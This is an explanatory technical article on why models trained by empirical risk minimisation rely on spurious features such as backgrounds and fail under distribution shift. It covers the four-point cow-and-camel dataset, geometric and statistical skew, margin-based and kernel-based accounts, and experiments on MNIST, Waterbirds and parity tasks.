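# Out-of-distribution failure of empirical risk minimisation when spurious features grow stronger

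## What do empirical risk minimisation, spurious feature and distribution shift mean?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train a predictive model. A developer collects examples, each an input paired with its correct answer (the label), and a training procedure searches for the model with the lowest average error on them. The resulting model uses whatever properties of the input help to predict the label in the training examples, including spurious features, which are properties whose link to the label does not hold in later data. If a spurious feature later points to the wrong label, or is much stronger than it was in training, a model that was almost perfect on data like its training examples can make many errors.

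### The ERM objective

Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set the problem out as follows. Inputs x come from a fixed but unknown distribution, and a "supervisor" supplies a label y for each. The learner has a family of functions f(x, w) to choose from, where w stands for the adjustable weights. A loss function L(y, f(x, w)) puts a number on how wrong a prediction is. The quantity worth minimising is the risk, the expected loss over the whole distribution P:

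$$R(w) = \int L(y, f(x,w))\, dP(x,y)$$

Nobody knows P, so nobody can compute R(w). ERM puts the average loss on the n training examples in its place,

$$E(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i,w))$$

and picks the weights that make this average smallest. Least squares and maximum likelihood are both special cases. When the data come from several sources, such as different hospitals or different countries, ERM pools them and ignores which example came from where.

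### What the classical guarantees cover

Low average loss on a sample is only useful if it implies low risk, and statistical learning theory says when it does. Take the error rate as the loss, and let h be the VC dimension of the family of functions: the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. (For linear rules in d dimensions, h is d + 1.) Vapnik's bound states that, with probability at least 1 − η, every function in the family satisfies

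$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{h(\ln(2n/h)+1) - \ln \eta}{n}}$$

The square root shrinks as the sample grows relative to h. The bound holds for any P, but the true error on the left is the error under the same P that produced the training examples. The bound therefore applies to in-distribution (ID) data and does not limit the error on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from some other distribution.

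*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) illustrates the gap with a classifier of cats and dogs. Suppose every training photo happens to have a red pixel in its top-left corner. One rule labels each photo by the animal in it. Another does the same when the corner pixel is red, but swaps the two labels when the pixel is any other colour. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and more data from the same source would never distinguish them, but they disagree on every photo with a yellow corner pixel.

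Good performance on training data guarantees good performance on test data only under some extra assumption. Older bounds from domain adaptation add a term for how well the family of functions can tell training data from test data, but in the pixel example that term can reach its maximum, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Aaronson and colleagues prove a more usable result for rules that depend on only a few features. With enough training examples, any such rule that fits them all will also do well on a test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features used by the true rule and the learned rule, even if everything else changes arbitrarily. Because the match must include the learned rule's features, a model that depends on the corner pixel loses the guarantee as soon as the pixel changes.

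### Core and spurious features

The usual example uses pictures of cows and camels. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), most training pictures of cows show green pastures and most pictures of camels show deserts. The trained network fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it could reduce its training error by classifying green pictures as cows and beige ones as camels. The animal's shape is a core feature, a property whose relation to the label stays the same in every setting under consideration. The background is a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label in training but whose relation to it can change.

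Arjovsky and colleagues imagine that 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another show pastures. The difference is a clue that the background is unreliable. Pooling equal numbers of cow pictures from both countries hides this difference, leaving only the 85% average.

Informally, a correlation is spurious when we do not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a formal definition that splits the input into two parts, $x = (x_c, x_s)$. The part $x_c$ is core if its distribution given the label is the same in training and test, $P_{\text{train}}(x_c \mid y) = P_{\text{test}}(x_c \mid y)$, and $x_s$ is spurious if its distribution given the label differs, $P_{\text{train}}(x_s \mid y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x_s \mid y)$. In images of cows, for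 example, the distribution of backgrounds changes between training and test while the distribution of body shapes stays the same.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, instead require $P(y \mid x_c)$, the distribution of the label given the shape, to stay fixed. This requirement is slightly weaker. If the share of cows stays constant, fixing the distribution of shapes given the label also fixes $P(y \mid x_c)$, but the converse fails because the mix of cow shapes can change while $P(y \mid x_c)$ stays fixed.

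Researchers have not settled on one definition of a spurious feature. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three: a feature that gives high accuracy on in-distribution data but fails under shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) sorted 287 papers by their use of "spurious". The most common meaning, found in 44% of them, was a correlation that does not generalise to unseen data. Other meanings were irrelevant to the task (36%), harmful (28%) and unlike what a human would use (18%), with some papers counted more than once. Very few papers relied on a formal causal definition.

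In the generalisation sense, whether a feature is spurious depends on where the model is meant to be used. Grass, for example, predicts cows very well as long as the photographs keep coming from the same farms.

### The four-point data set

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, reduce the cows and camels to two numbers per picture. The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The core feature equals the label, $x_{\text{core}} = y$. The spurious feature $x_{\text{sp}}$ equals $yB$ with probability p and $-yB$ otherwise, where p is at least 0.5 and less than 1. The number p is the correlation strength and B, a positive number, is the feature scale. With equally many cows and camels the training data look like this:

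| Picture | Label y | Core feature | Spurious feature | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | +1 | +1 | +B | p/2 |
| Camel on sand | −1 | −1 | −B | p/2 |
| Cow on sand | +1 | +1 | −B | (1 − p)/2 |
| Camel on grass | −1 | −1 | +B | (1 − p)/2 |

The background suggests the correct label in aligned examples (cows on grass and camels on sand) and the wrong label in conflicting examples (cows on sand and camels on grass). A rule that uses only the core feature classifies all four combinations correctly, so a model can fit the data without relying on the background.

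The scale B is separate from p and can be large. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) includes an artificial cow-and-camel problem whose background coordinates have a hundred times the scale of the animal coordinates.

A linear classifier turns the two numbers into a score, $w_{\text{core}} x_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{sp}} x_{\text{sp}}$, and predicts "cow" if the score is positive. Multiplying the score by the true label gives the margin $u$, which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Two common loss functions, the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-u})$ and the exponential loss $e^{-u}$, depend only on the margin. Both keep falling as the margin grows but never reach zero.

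Gradient descent, the usual way to minimise such a loss, changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If a linear rule can classify all the training examples correctly, the weights keep growing forever, and what matters is the direction they grow in. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, the linear classifier with the smallest weight norm (the length of the weight vector) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. For almost all data sets, the remaining distance shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps.

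### How test data can differ from training data

Distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions. With a single spurious feature, the same backgrounds can appear at test time but relate differently to the label. The correlation can weaken until p is 0.5 and grass carries no information about the label, or it can reverse, so that most cows stand on sand. In the extreme case, p is 0 at test time and every image has the background that usually went with the other label in training.

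The magnitude can also change while the correlation holds. The test inputs then contain $+B'$ and $-B'$, with $B'$ larger than $B$, as when the grass is a more vivid green than in any training photo. Both can change at once, as when the vivid grass is behind the camels. Nagarajan and colleagues restrict the spurious feature to two values only in training, so that they can test shifts within and beyond that range.

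Ye and colleagues measure shift along two dimensions that nearly match this division. Correlation shift concerns feature values that occur in both distributions but with a different link to the label. Diversity shift concerns values that occur in only one of them. The distinction is still current: *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) uses it, and treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the label given the input does not. Write P for the training distribution, Q for the test distribution and z for a value of the non-core feature. For a feature with finitely many values the two measures are

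$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z\ \text{in both}} \sqrt{P(z)Q(z)} \sum_y |P(y \mid z) - Q(y \mid z)|, \qquad D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z\ \text{in one only}} |P(z) - Q(z)|$$

and both lie between 0 and 1. In the four-point data set with balanced labels, moving the correlation strength from p to $p'$ gives a correlation shift of exactly $|p - p'|$ and no diversity shift. Moving the scale from B to any other value gives a diversity shift of 1, the maximum, and a correlation shift of 0, because training and test no longer share any value of the feature. So a 1% increase in scale gets the same score as a hundredfold one, and the score is the same whether the stronger background agrees with the label or contradicts it. For the errors of a classifier, both of these matter a great deal.

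Suppose training has left a positive weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ on the background. At test-time scale $B'$, an aligned example has margin $w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{sp}}B'$. A stronger background raises this margin and makes the model more confident in an answer that was already right. A conflicting example has margin $w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{sp}}B'$, which falls as the background grows stronger. Swapping an aligned background for a conflicting one at the original scale $B$ lowers the margin by $2w_{\text{sp}}B$, and increasing the scale lowers it further. A stronger spurious feature can therefore add errors only on conflicting examples, so a test set made up entirely of aligned examples would show no harm.

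A change can also be independent of the label. If the same positive amount c is added to the spurious feature of every input, every score rises by $w_{\text{sp}}c$, which increases the margin for cows and reduces it for camels. If c is large enough, the model classifies every input as a cow, and its accuracy on a balanced test set drops to 50%. Nagarajan and colleagues built an image version by drawing a line into every picture, whatever its class, then brightening the line at test time, much as a faulty camera might.

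Arjovsky and colleagues have an early example of the same thing in regression, where the model predicts a quantity instead of a class. A core variable $X_1$ causes Y, and Y in turn causes a second variable $X_2$, with random noise at each step:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

The training data come from two settings, one with σ² = 10 and the other with σ² = 20. $X_2$ tracks Y more closely than $X_1$ does, so least squares on equal amounts of data from each setting puts a weight of 15/16 on $X_2$ and 1/16 on $X_1$. These weights give the best linear prediction for the pooled data. If a test setting fixes $X_2$ at one million, which the definition of the possible settings allows, the model predicts Y to be near 940,000, although Y itself has not changed. Only the rule that gives $X_2$ no weight keeps its error finite however far $X_2$ moves.

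### A short history

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) introduced the example of cows on beaches to this literature. A commercial image tagger correctly labelled a cow in an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water and seashore and not cow. The paper's main experiment used pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at 20 sites in the American Southwest. A network misclassified 19% of the animals in new pictures from its training sites and 41% in pictures from sites not used in training. The overall mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. Background, lighting and camera type can all differ between sites, and the experiment could not attribute the errors to any one of them.

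A year later, Arjovsky and colleagues turned the anecdote into a formal problem. They proposed keeping data from different settings separate and looking for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every setting. They also popularised Colored MNIST, a test that uses handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many separate findings under the name "shortcut learning". It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on in-distribution tests but fails on out-of-distribution ones. It also connects shortcuts to much older observations, including a story about rats that seemed to tell the walls of a maze apart by colour but were smelling the paint.

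Nagarajan and colleagues noticed that existing explanations assumed either that the core feature did not perfectly predict the label or that it was harder to learn than the spurious feature. They removed both difficulties and ERM still failed, because of the geometry of the training data and the slowness of gradient descent. Their tests on neural networks varied both the scale of the spurious feature and its correlation with the label, whereas most earlier discussion of cows and camels concerned swapped backgrounds.

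## Why does training rely on a spurious feature when a reliable one is available?

### When the core feature is noisy

The simplest answer applies when the core feature leaves some doubt about the label. If a cow is half hidden behind a fence, the grass around it is useful evidence, and any method that makes full use of its training data will use the grass. Nagarajan and colleagues describe this case with two numbers per example. The core feature is the label plus random noise of variance $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$, and the spurious feature is the label plus independent noise of variance $\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2$. If the noise is Gaussian and the classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier on the training distribution predicts the sign of

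$$\frac{x_{\text{core}}}{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2} + \frac{x_{\text{sp}}}{\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2}$$

The printed formula divides by the standard deviations, but the algebra shows that it should divide by the variances. Suppose the noise variance is 1 for the core feature and 4 for the spurious one. A rule that uses only the core feature is right on 84.1% of examples, and the combined rule is right on 86.8%. If the spurious feature later equals minus the label plus the same noise, the combined rule's accuracy drops to 74.9%, while the core-only rule's stays at 84.1%.

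Better optimisation or more data from the same source would not prevent this, because the combined rule is the best one for that source. But as the noise in the core feature shrinks to zero, the weight on the spurious feature becomes negligible compared with the weight on the core feature. The explanation therefore doesn't account for classifiers that rely on backgrounds even in clear photographs of cows, which show everything needed to label the animal.

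### The puzzle of the perfect core feature

To find out why, Nagarajan and colleagues defined a class of tasks that ought to be easy. The core features determine the label perfectly and have the same distribution in training and test. Within each class, the spurious feature is independent of the core features, so the background doesn't help predict which particular cow is in the picture. The spurious feature takes only two values in training and occupies its own input coordinate, separate from the core features. Each condition rules out a different, less basic reason for failure.

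The four-point data set meets all of them, and its max-margin classifier ignores the background completely. To give every example a margin of at least 1, the weights must satisfy one condition for the aligned examples and one for the conflicting examples:

$$w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{sp}}B \ge 1, \qquad w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{sp}}B \ge 1$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $w_{\text{core}} \ge 1$, so the smallest weights that work are $w_{\text{core}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{sp}} = 0$. These weights do not depend on the correlation strength p, so they would be the same even if 99.9% of the cows stood on grass.

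Yet linear classifiers fail on other tasks that meet the same conditions. Nagarajan and colleagues built one such task from the handwritten digits of MNIST, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They multiplied each image by a random matrix and set the negative results to zero, which gave 50,000 core features per image, enough for a linear classifier to separate the training images perfectly. They then appended one spurious feature, either +100 or −100, with a magnitude about a tenth of the norm of the core feature vector. This feature agreed with the label with probability p in training and always disagreed with it at test time. As they raised p from 0.5 to 1, the test accuracy of the max-margin classifier fell progressively. Accuracy fell similarly on a task made from two classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

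### Geometric skew

The four-point data set lacks the variety of real images. All its cows have the same core feature, so weights that fit one cow fit them all. Real cows differ, and each new training example adds a condition that the weights must meet, so the smallest norm of weights that fit the data cannot fall as the data set grows. This norm stays constant in the four-point data but rises with the number of examples in the random features of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

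Nagarajan and colleagues observed this rise but did not derive it. They suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult images, which need larger weights. Margin is less clearly defined for neural networks, so for those they measured how far the weights move from their starting values before the network fits the data. That distance also grew with the size of the data set, although it levelled off in a run where they reduced the learning rate over time.

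The conflicting examples are a small part of the data, so a classifier can fit just those examples using core features with a small weight norm. The norm $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ is the smallest that core weights can have while giving every training example a margin of at least 1. The norm $\|w_{\text{con}}\|$ is the smallest they can have while giving every conflicting example that margin and putting no aligned example on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The geometric skew is the gap between these two norms.

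There are now two ways to fit all the data. Core features alone cost $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. Alternatively, a spurious weight of 1/B gives each aligned example a margin of 1 and pushes each conflicting example down by 1. Doubling $w_{\text{con}}$ then lifts the conflicting examples by 2, which leaves them with the required margin of 1. This second classifier has norm

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{B^2} + 4\|w_{\text{con}}\|^2}$$

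For example, let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be 10, $\|w_{\text{con}}\|$ be 2 and B be 1. A classifier that uses only core features needs a norm of 10, while one that uses the shortcut with a correction needs a norm of about 4.1. The max-margin classifier has the smallest norm, so it cannot be one that uses only core features.

This comparison also shows how large the spurious weight must be. The spurious feature can add at most $w_{\text{sp}}B$ to any margin, so the core features must supply at least $1 - w_{\text{sp}}B$ on every example, which costs at least $(1 - w_{\text{sp}}B)\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. That cost cannot exceed the norm of the shortcut classifier. Rearranging gives the lower bound in the proof of Theorem 1:

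$$w_{\text{sp}}B \ge 1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\text{con}}\|^2}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2} + \frac{1}{4B^2\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2}}$$

The theorem as printed has the ratio of norms under the root, but the proof yields the square of that ratio. In the example, the squared version gives a spurious weight of at least 0.59, while the printed version gives a lower bound of only about 0.1. The proof shows that the weight is also positive only if the norm for the conflicting examples is less than about half the norm for the aligned ones.

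A matching argument gives an upper bound. A positive spurious weight lowers the margins of the conflicting examples, and the core features have to make up the loss. They must therefore give those examples a margin of $1 + w_{\text{sp}}B$, and the total cost must still not exceed $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. It follows that

$$w_{\text{sp}}B \le \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\text{con}}\|} - 1$$

Strictly, this bound uses a slightly smaller norm that ignores the aligned examples, but the two norms were nearly equal in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 data. In the example the upper bound is 4, far above the lower bound, and Nagarajan and colleagues did not intend either as a precise estimate. The bounds still explain the trend in the MNIST test. As p approaches 1, few conflicting examples remain, the ratio $\|w_{\text{con}}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ approaches zero, and $w_{\text{sp}}B$ must be about 1 or more.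 Reversing the spurious feature then lowers an aligned example's margin by about 2, so a margin of 1 falls to about −1. As p approaches 0.5, the two norms become similar and the upper bound forces the spurious weight towards zero. In the four-point data the norms are equal for every p, so training did not rely on the spurious feature there.

When the spurious feature's scale B is very small, the 1/B² term heavily penalises using it, so including it does little to increase the max-margin classifier's margin unless conflicting examples are extremely rare.

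Training can also rely on spurious features when the conditions for an easy task are relaxed. Suppose there are D spurious features, each agreeing with the label slightly more often than not. With enough of them, the sign of their sum matches the label on every training example. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, if each feature agrees with probability above (1 + c)/2, the norm of the spurious weights is at least $c\sqrt{D}/2$ times the core weight, so a hundred thousand weak features can together outweigh a core feature that predicts the label perfectly.

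A classifier can rely on a spurious feature even when that feature is uncorrelated with the label. For example, one coordinate might equal the label, and a second might equal the label plus a disturbance of ±0.5 that is independent of the label. The second coordinate still has the right sign on every example, so the max-margin classifier uses both, with weights of 0.8 and 0.4. The disturbance therefore enters the score with weight 0.4, although it doesn't help predict the label. Nagarajan and colleagues offer this explanation for the image network that failed when they brightened a line present in every picture. The line was in a colour channel that also contained a faint copy of the image. When they erased the copy and left only the line in that channel, changing the line's brightness no longer reduced the network's accuracy.

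### Statistical skew

Gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier as training continues indefinitely, but in practice training stops. On the four-point data, the classifier being trained relies on the spurious feature for a long time, even though the max-margin classifier does not rely on it.

The cause is visible in the first step. Under the exponential loss, each example pulls the weights in the direction $y x$ with a strength of $e^{-u}$, where u is its current margin. If the weights start at zero, every margin is zero and every example pulls equally hard. The core weight then moves in proportion to 1, the average of $y x_{\text{core}}$. The spurious weight moves in proportion to

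$$pB - (1-p)B = (2p-1)B$$

With p = 0.9 and B = 1, the spurious weight moves 0.8 units for every unit the core weight moves. With the same p and B = 10, it moves 8 units. It does not move at all only when p = 0.5.

After this start the pulls weaken as the margins grow. The spurious weight keeps changing at a rate proportional to

$$p\,e^{-w_{\text{sp}}B} - (1-p)\,e^{w_{\text{sp}}B}$$

The first term comes from the aligned examples, which are numerous but already well classified, and the second from the conflicting examples, which are few but have higher losses. The terms balance at $w_{\text{sp}} = \frac{1}{2B}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In the idealised case of infinitely small steps, the spurious weight rises towards this value and never decreases. The classifier approaches the core-only direction only because the core weight keeps growing. Since both terms shrink exponentially with the margin,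 the core weight grows only logarithmically with the training time $t$.

Theorem 2 of Nagarajan and colleagues extends this to any easy task without geometric skew, meaning that the core features have the same distribution among aligned and conflicting training examples. Let r(t) be the size of the spurious feature's contribution to the score, $w_{\text{sp}}B$, divided by the size of the core features' contribution. After a long enough training time t,

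$$\frac{\alpha}{\ln t}\,\Big[\ln(1+p) - \ln\big(1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)\Big] \;\le\; r(t) \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{\ln t}\,\Big[\ln p - \ln(1-p)\Big]$$

The constants α and β are positive and do not depend on t. In the full version, the lower bound also depends on B and on the largest margin of any training example under the max-margin classifier. Both bounds are zero at p = 0.5 and grow with p. Because they depend on 1/ln t, the ratio declines so slowly that halving it requires squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand steps to a million. In simulations on the four-point data with the logistic loss, the spurious share of the weight vector appeared to stall at a level that rose with p, even after long training.

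Geometric and statistical skew respond to different changes in the data. Duplicating the aligned examples increases the statistical skew but leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged, and Nagarajan and colleagues used this to isolate the effect of statistical skew in neural networks. Removing the geometric skew does not stop the first step of gradient descent from putting weight on the spurious feature. They also proved that linear models on easy tasks do not rely on the spurious feature when both skews are absent, so the two skews fully explain the reliance for this narrow class.

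### Fitting the conflicting examples with noise

A classifier can give the background some weight and still classify every image correctly if it gives the animal enough weight, so a positive spurious weight does not by itself mean poor accuracy. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, raised this objection to the geometric account and gave an example with a positive spurious weight and 100% test accuracy. They then looked for conditions under which the spurious feature outweighs the core feature.

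Their data are in effect the four-point data set with added noise. Each input has d coordinates,

$$x = (Bz,\; y,\; \delta), \qquad z = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}, \qquad \delta \sim N(0, I_{d-2})$$

where the label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The second coordinate is a perfect core feature, and the d − 2 coordinates in δ are random numbers unrelated to the label.

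Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier with the logistic loss on 1,000 such examples, with d = 300, B = 10 and p = 0.9, and tested it on 1,000 examples with p = 0.1. It reached 100% accuracy on the training data but under 40% on the test data, which is worse than guessing. Test accuracy was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the training set. The training loss was around $10^{-9}$, so the optimiser had not got stuck at a poor fit. Test accuracy was about 90% on examples where the spurious feature pointed to the correct label and about 30% where it pointed to the wrong one.

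A rule based on the spurious feature gets every conflicting example wrong, so something else must have fitted the conflicting examples in training. That something was the noise. Suppose there are k conflicting examples, and set the weights on the noise coordinates to

$$w_{\text{noise}} = \gamma \sum_{i\ \text{conflicting}} y_i \delta_i$$

for some small number γ. For a conflicting training example, this sum includes the example's own noise vector, and the product of that vector with itself is about d. Its margin therefore rises by roughly γd. For an aligned example, the sum contains only unrelated random vectors, whose products average to zero with a spread of about $\gamma\sqrt{kd}$. If d is large compared with k, the noise weights correct the conflicting examples and hardly disturb the others. In plainer terms, the classifier has memorised them.

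The cost is easy to estimate. The core feature alone needs a squared norm of 1. A spurious weight of 1/B plus enough noise weight to lift the conflicting examples by 2 needs about

$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}$$

With B = 10, d = 300 and ten conflicting examples, this is about 0.14, far below 1. The estimate leaves out the disturbance to the aligned examples, and including it requires somewhat more dimensions.

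The theorem of Puli and colleagues makes the argument exact. There are constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $N_0$ such that, if the number of examples n exceeds $N_0$, fewer than a tenth of them are conflicting, and

$$d \ge C_1 k \log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}$$

then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the max-margin classifier has $w_{\text{sp}}B > w_{\text{core}}$. On a new conflicting example the memorised noise is of no use. The score is then centred on the negative number $w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{sp}}B$ (after multiplying by the label), so the accuracy on such examples is at most 50%.

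Many earlier explanations required overparameterisation, meaning more adjustable weights than training examples, but this one does not. The noise has to fit only the k conflicting examples, so d must be large relative to k but can be smaller than n. A statistician would not usually expect problems from a plain logistic regression with 300 weights and 1,000 examples, especially when one input equals the label.

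The theorem requires fewer than 100 conflicting examples, and the experiment should contain about 100. With k = 100, the estimate above is about 1.35, which exceeds the core feature's value of 1, so the classifier constructed in the proof does not account for this run. A tiny training loss also does not show that the direction of the weights has settled, since the direction converges only at a logarithmic rate. With B = 10, the first gradient step favours the spurious weight by eight to one, and this early advantage may well explain part of the result that Puli and colleagues attribute to the max-margin limit.

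The theorem of Puli and colleagues is compatible with the geometric account and helps explain where the skew comes from. If the noise coordinates count among the non-spurious features, fitting the conflicting examples alone takes a weight norm of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, while fitting the whole data set takes a norm close to 1 when n is much larger than d. This difference is a geometric skew, and it arises because a few examples can be memorised with much smaller weights than a large number can. Puli and colleagues also argue that simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to fit simple functions first, cannot explain the reliance on the spurious feature. In their data the spurious and core features are equally simple, and a preference for what is learned early would not explain why the better feature fails to take over later. They conclude that the problem is the drive towards ever larger margins,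 and they propose losses that encourage uniform margins across examples.

### Predictivity and availability

The effect of the scale B already suggests that how often a feature matches the label matters less than one would expect. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the share of training examples in which the feature's sign matches the label, which for a spurious feature is the correlation strength p. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. They varied availability both by multiplying a feature by a larger number, much like raising B, and by passing it through random nonlinear layers that a model would have to undo.

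Hermann and colleagues used artificial data with a core feature that is right 90% of the time and a correlated shortcut that is right no more often. Because the core feature is imperfect, the best possible classifier may also use the shortcut. They therefore measured shortcut bias as the model's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best classifier, so that reliance explained by the core feature's errors doesn't count as bias. When the two features were equally predictive, an eight-layer network favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available, the network favoured it even if it was less predictive. Adding layers increased the bias. Linear models showed little of it, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to produce it.

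The same pattern appeared in simple pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where availability was the number of pixels each shape covered. ResNet-18, a widely used image network with 18 layers, relied too much on the larger shape, even when it was less predictive than the smaller one. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason networks rely on them.

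Hermann and colleagues ran a more natural test with Waterbirds, a data set made by pasting photographs of land birds and waterbirds onto land or water backgrounds. They trained ResNet-18 on 1,200 images, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and setting the background's at several levels. They then tested it on aligned images, such as a waterbird on water, and on conflicting ones. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy rose sharply on aligned images and fell sharply on conflicting ones. The accuracy of the best statistical classifier would have changed far less. They found a similar result with photographs of faces, using "attractive" as the label and smiling as the other feature.

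By itself, this shows only that predictivity does not fully explain which feature the network relies on, and "availability" could be a name for whatever else matters. Experiments that changed the images give more convincing evidence. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey all raised accuracy on conflicting images at the same background predictivity. Blurring the background or covering it with noise also shifted reliance towards the bird. A network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, responded in the same direction, though the earlier training lessened the problem.

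How available a feature is depends on the architecture. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, tested small Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain stacks of fully connected layers. Each feature was a parity, meaning whether a hidden selection of half the bits in a string contained an odd number of ones. Lengthening the string makes the parity harder to find, and therefore less available, while random errors make it less predictive. The Transformers coped better than the MLPs with errors but worse with long strings.

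In one test Paren combined five short parities, each right 60% of the time, with a single parity that was always right. With 8,000 training examples, both MLPs and Transformers fitted the data but failed to use the perfect feature once its string reached ten bits, or fourteen if the weak features had only two bits each. When every batch contained new examples, the MLPs improved and the Transformers often got worse. In a simpler test with two features, both architectures learned to use the better one when given at least 80,000 examples, though the Transformers were allowed to train for longer. More data can therefore lead a model to use the reliable feature if training lasts long enough. The Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs at the same width setting and used different regularisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

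### The kernel account

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) makes some of this precise. It measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays nearly constant during training, so learning becomes a tractable linear problem.

Using this kernel, Hermann and colleagues analysed two-layer networks with two features of scale $a_1$ and $a_2$ and class means $\pm\mu_1$ and $\pm\mu_2$, where a larger μ means a more predictive feature. They proved that a linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their scales. With the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, the network is biased towards the more available feature whenever

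$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2) > 0$$

If the features are equally predictive, this holds whenever their scales differ. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%, it holds once the shortcut's scale is about 1.24 times the core feature's. The result gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It depends on a simplified formula for the kernel and on tightly packed classes. The difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

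Hermann and colleagues found that linear models ignore feature scale, but in the theorem of Puli and colleagues a linear classifier fails only when B is large. The loss functions explain most of this apparent contradiction. Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error, and a fully converged least-squares fit makes the same predictions whatever the scale of each feature, because a smaller weight exactly cancels a larger input. The max-margin classifier minimises the weight norm, so it favours features with a larger scale, which need less weight to have the same effect.

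Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, reached a different conclusion about linear networks by dropping the assumption of tightly packed classes. They model the data as clusters, large for the aligned examples and small for the conflicting ones. The kernel splits the network's output into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ that sets how fast training learns it. The remaining error along a pattern shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where η is the learning rate and t is training time. For a linear network, patterns that line up with the centres of large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so training learns the shortcut first.

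The shortcut also keeps more influence after training has converged. Let cluster k contain a share $\pi_k$ of the data, with its centre at distance $\|\mu_k\|$ from the origin, and let $s$ be the average variance within the clusters. If the centres are at right angles to each other, squared-error training gives the direction of cluster k a weight of size

$$\frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{s + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}$$

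Suppose two aligned clusters each contain 45% of the data and two conflicting clusters each contain 5%, all with centres at distance 1. If the average variance is 0.5, the weights are about 0.47 for the aligned clusters and 0.09 for the conflicting ones. If the variance is zero, all four weights are 1, regardless of cluster size. The effect therefore depends on variance within clusters, and earlier analyses that assumed zero variance could not have found it.

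Lim and colleagues use this result to argue against the claim that large margins are to blame. One loss that Puli and colleagues recommend penalises the model's squared output. As this penalty becomes very strong, the relative weights approach those of squared-error training, which still favour the larger clusters. In tests with four clusters in two dimensions, the decision boundary of a small ReLU network moved as predicted, so controlling the margin is not always enough to prevent reliance on the spurious feature.

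The two papers study different situations. In the data of Puli and colleagues, one coordinate equals the label exactly, so least squares with more examples than dimensions fits the label using that coordinate alone. In the data of Lim and colleagues, examples of the same class vary in every direction, so no linear function equals the label exactly. Their network converges to the best linear fit for the training distribution, and the shortcut improves that fit. This is close to the noisy-core explanation, even though the classes are almost perfectly separable.

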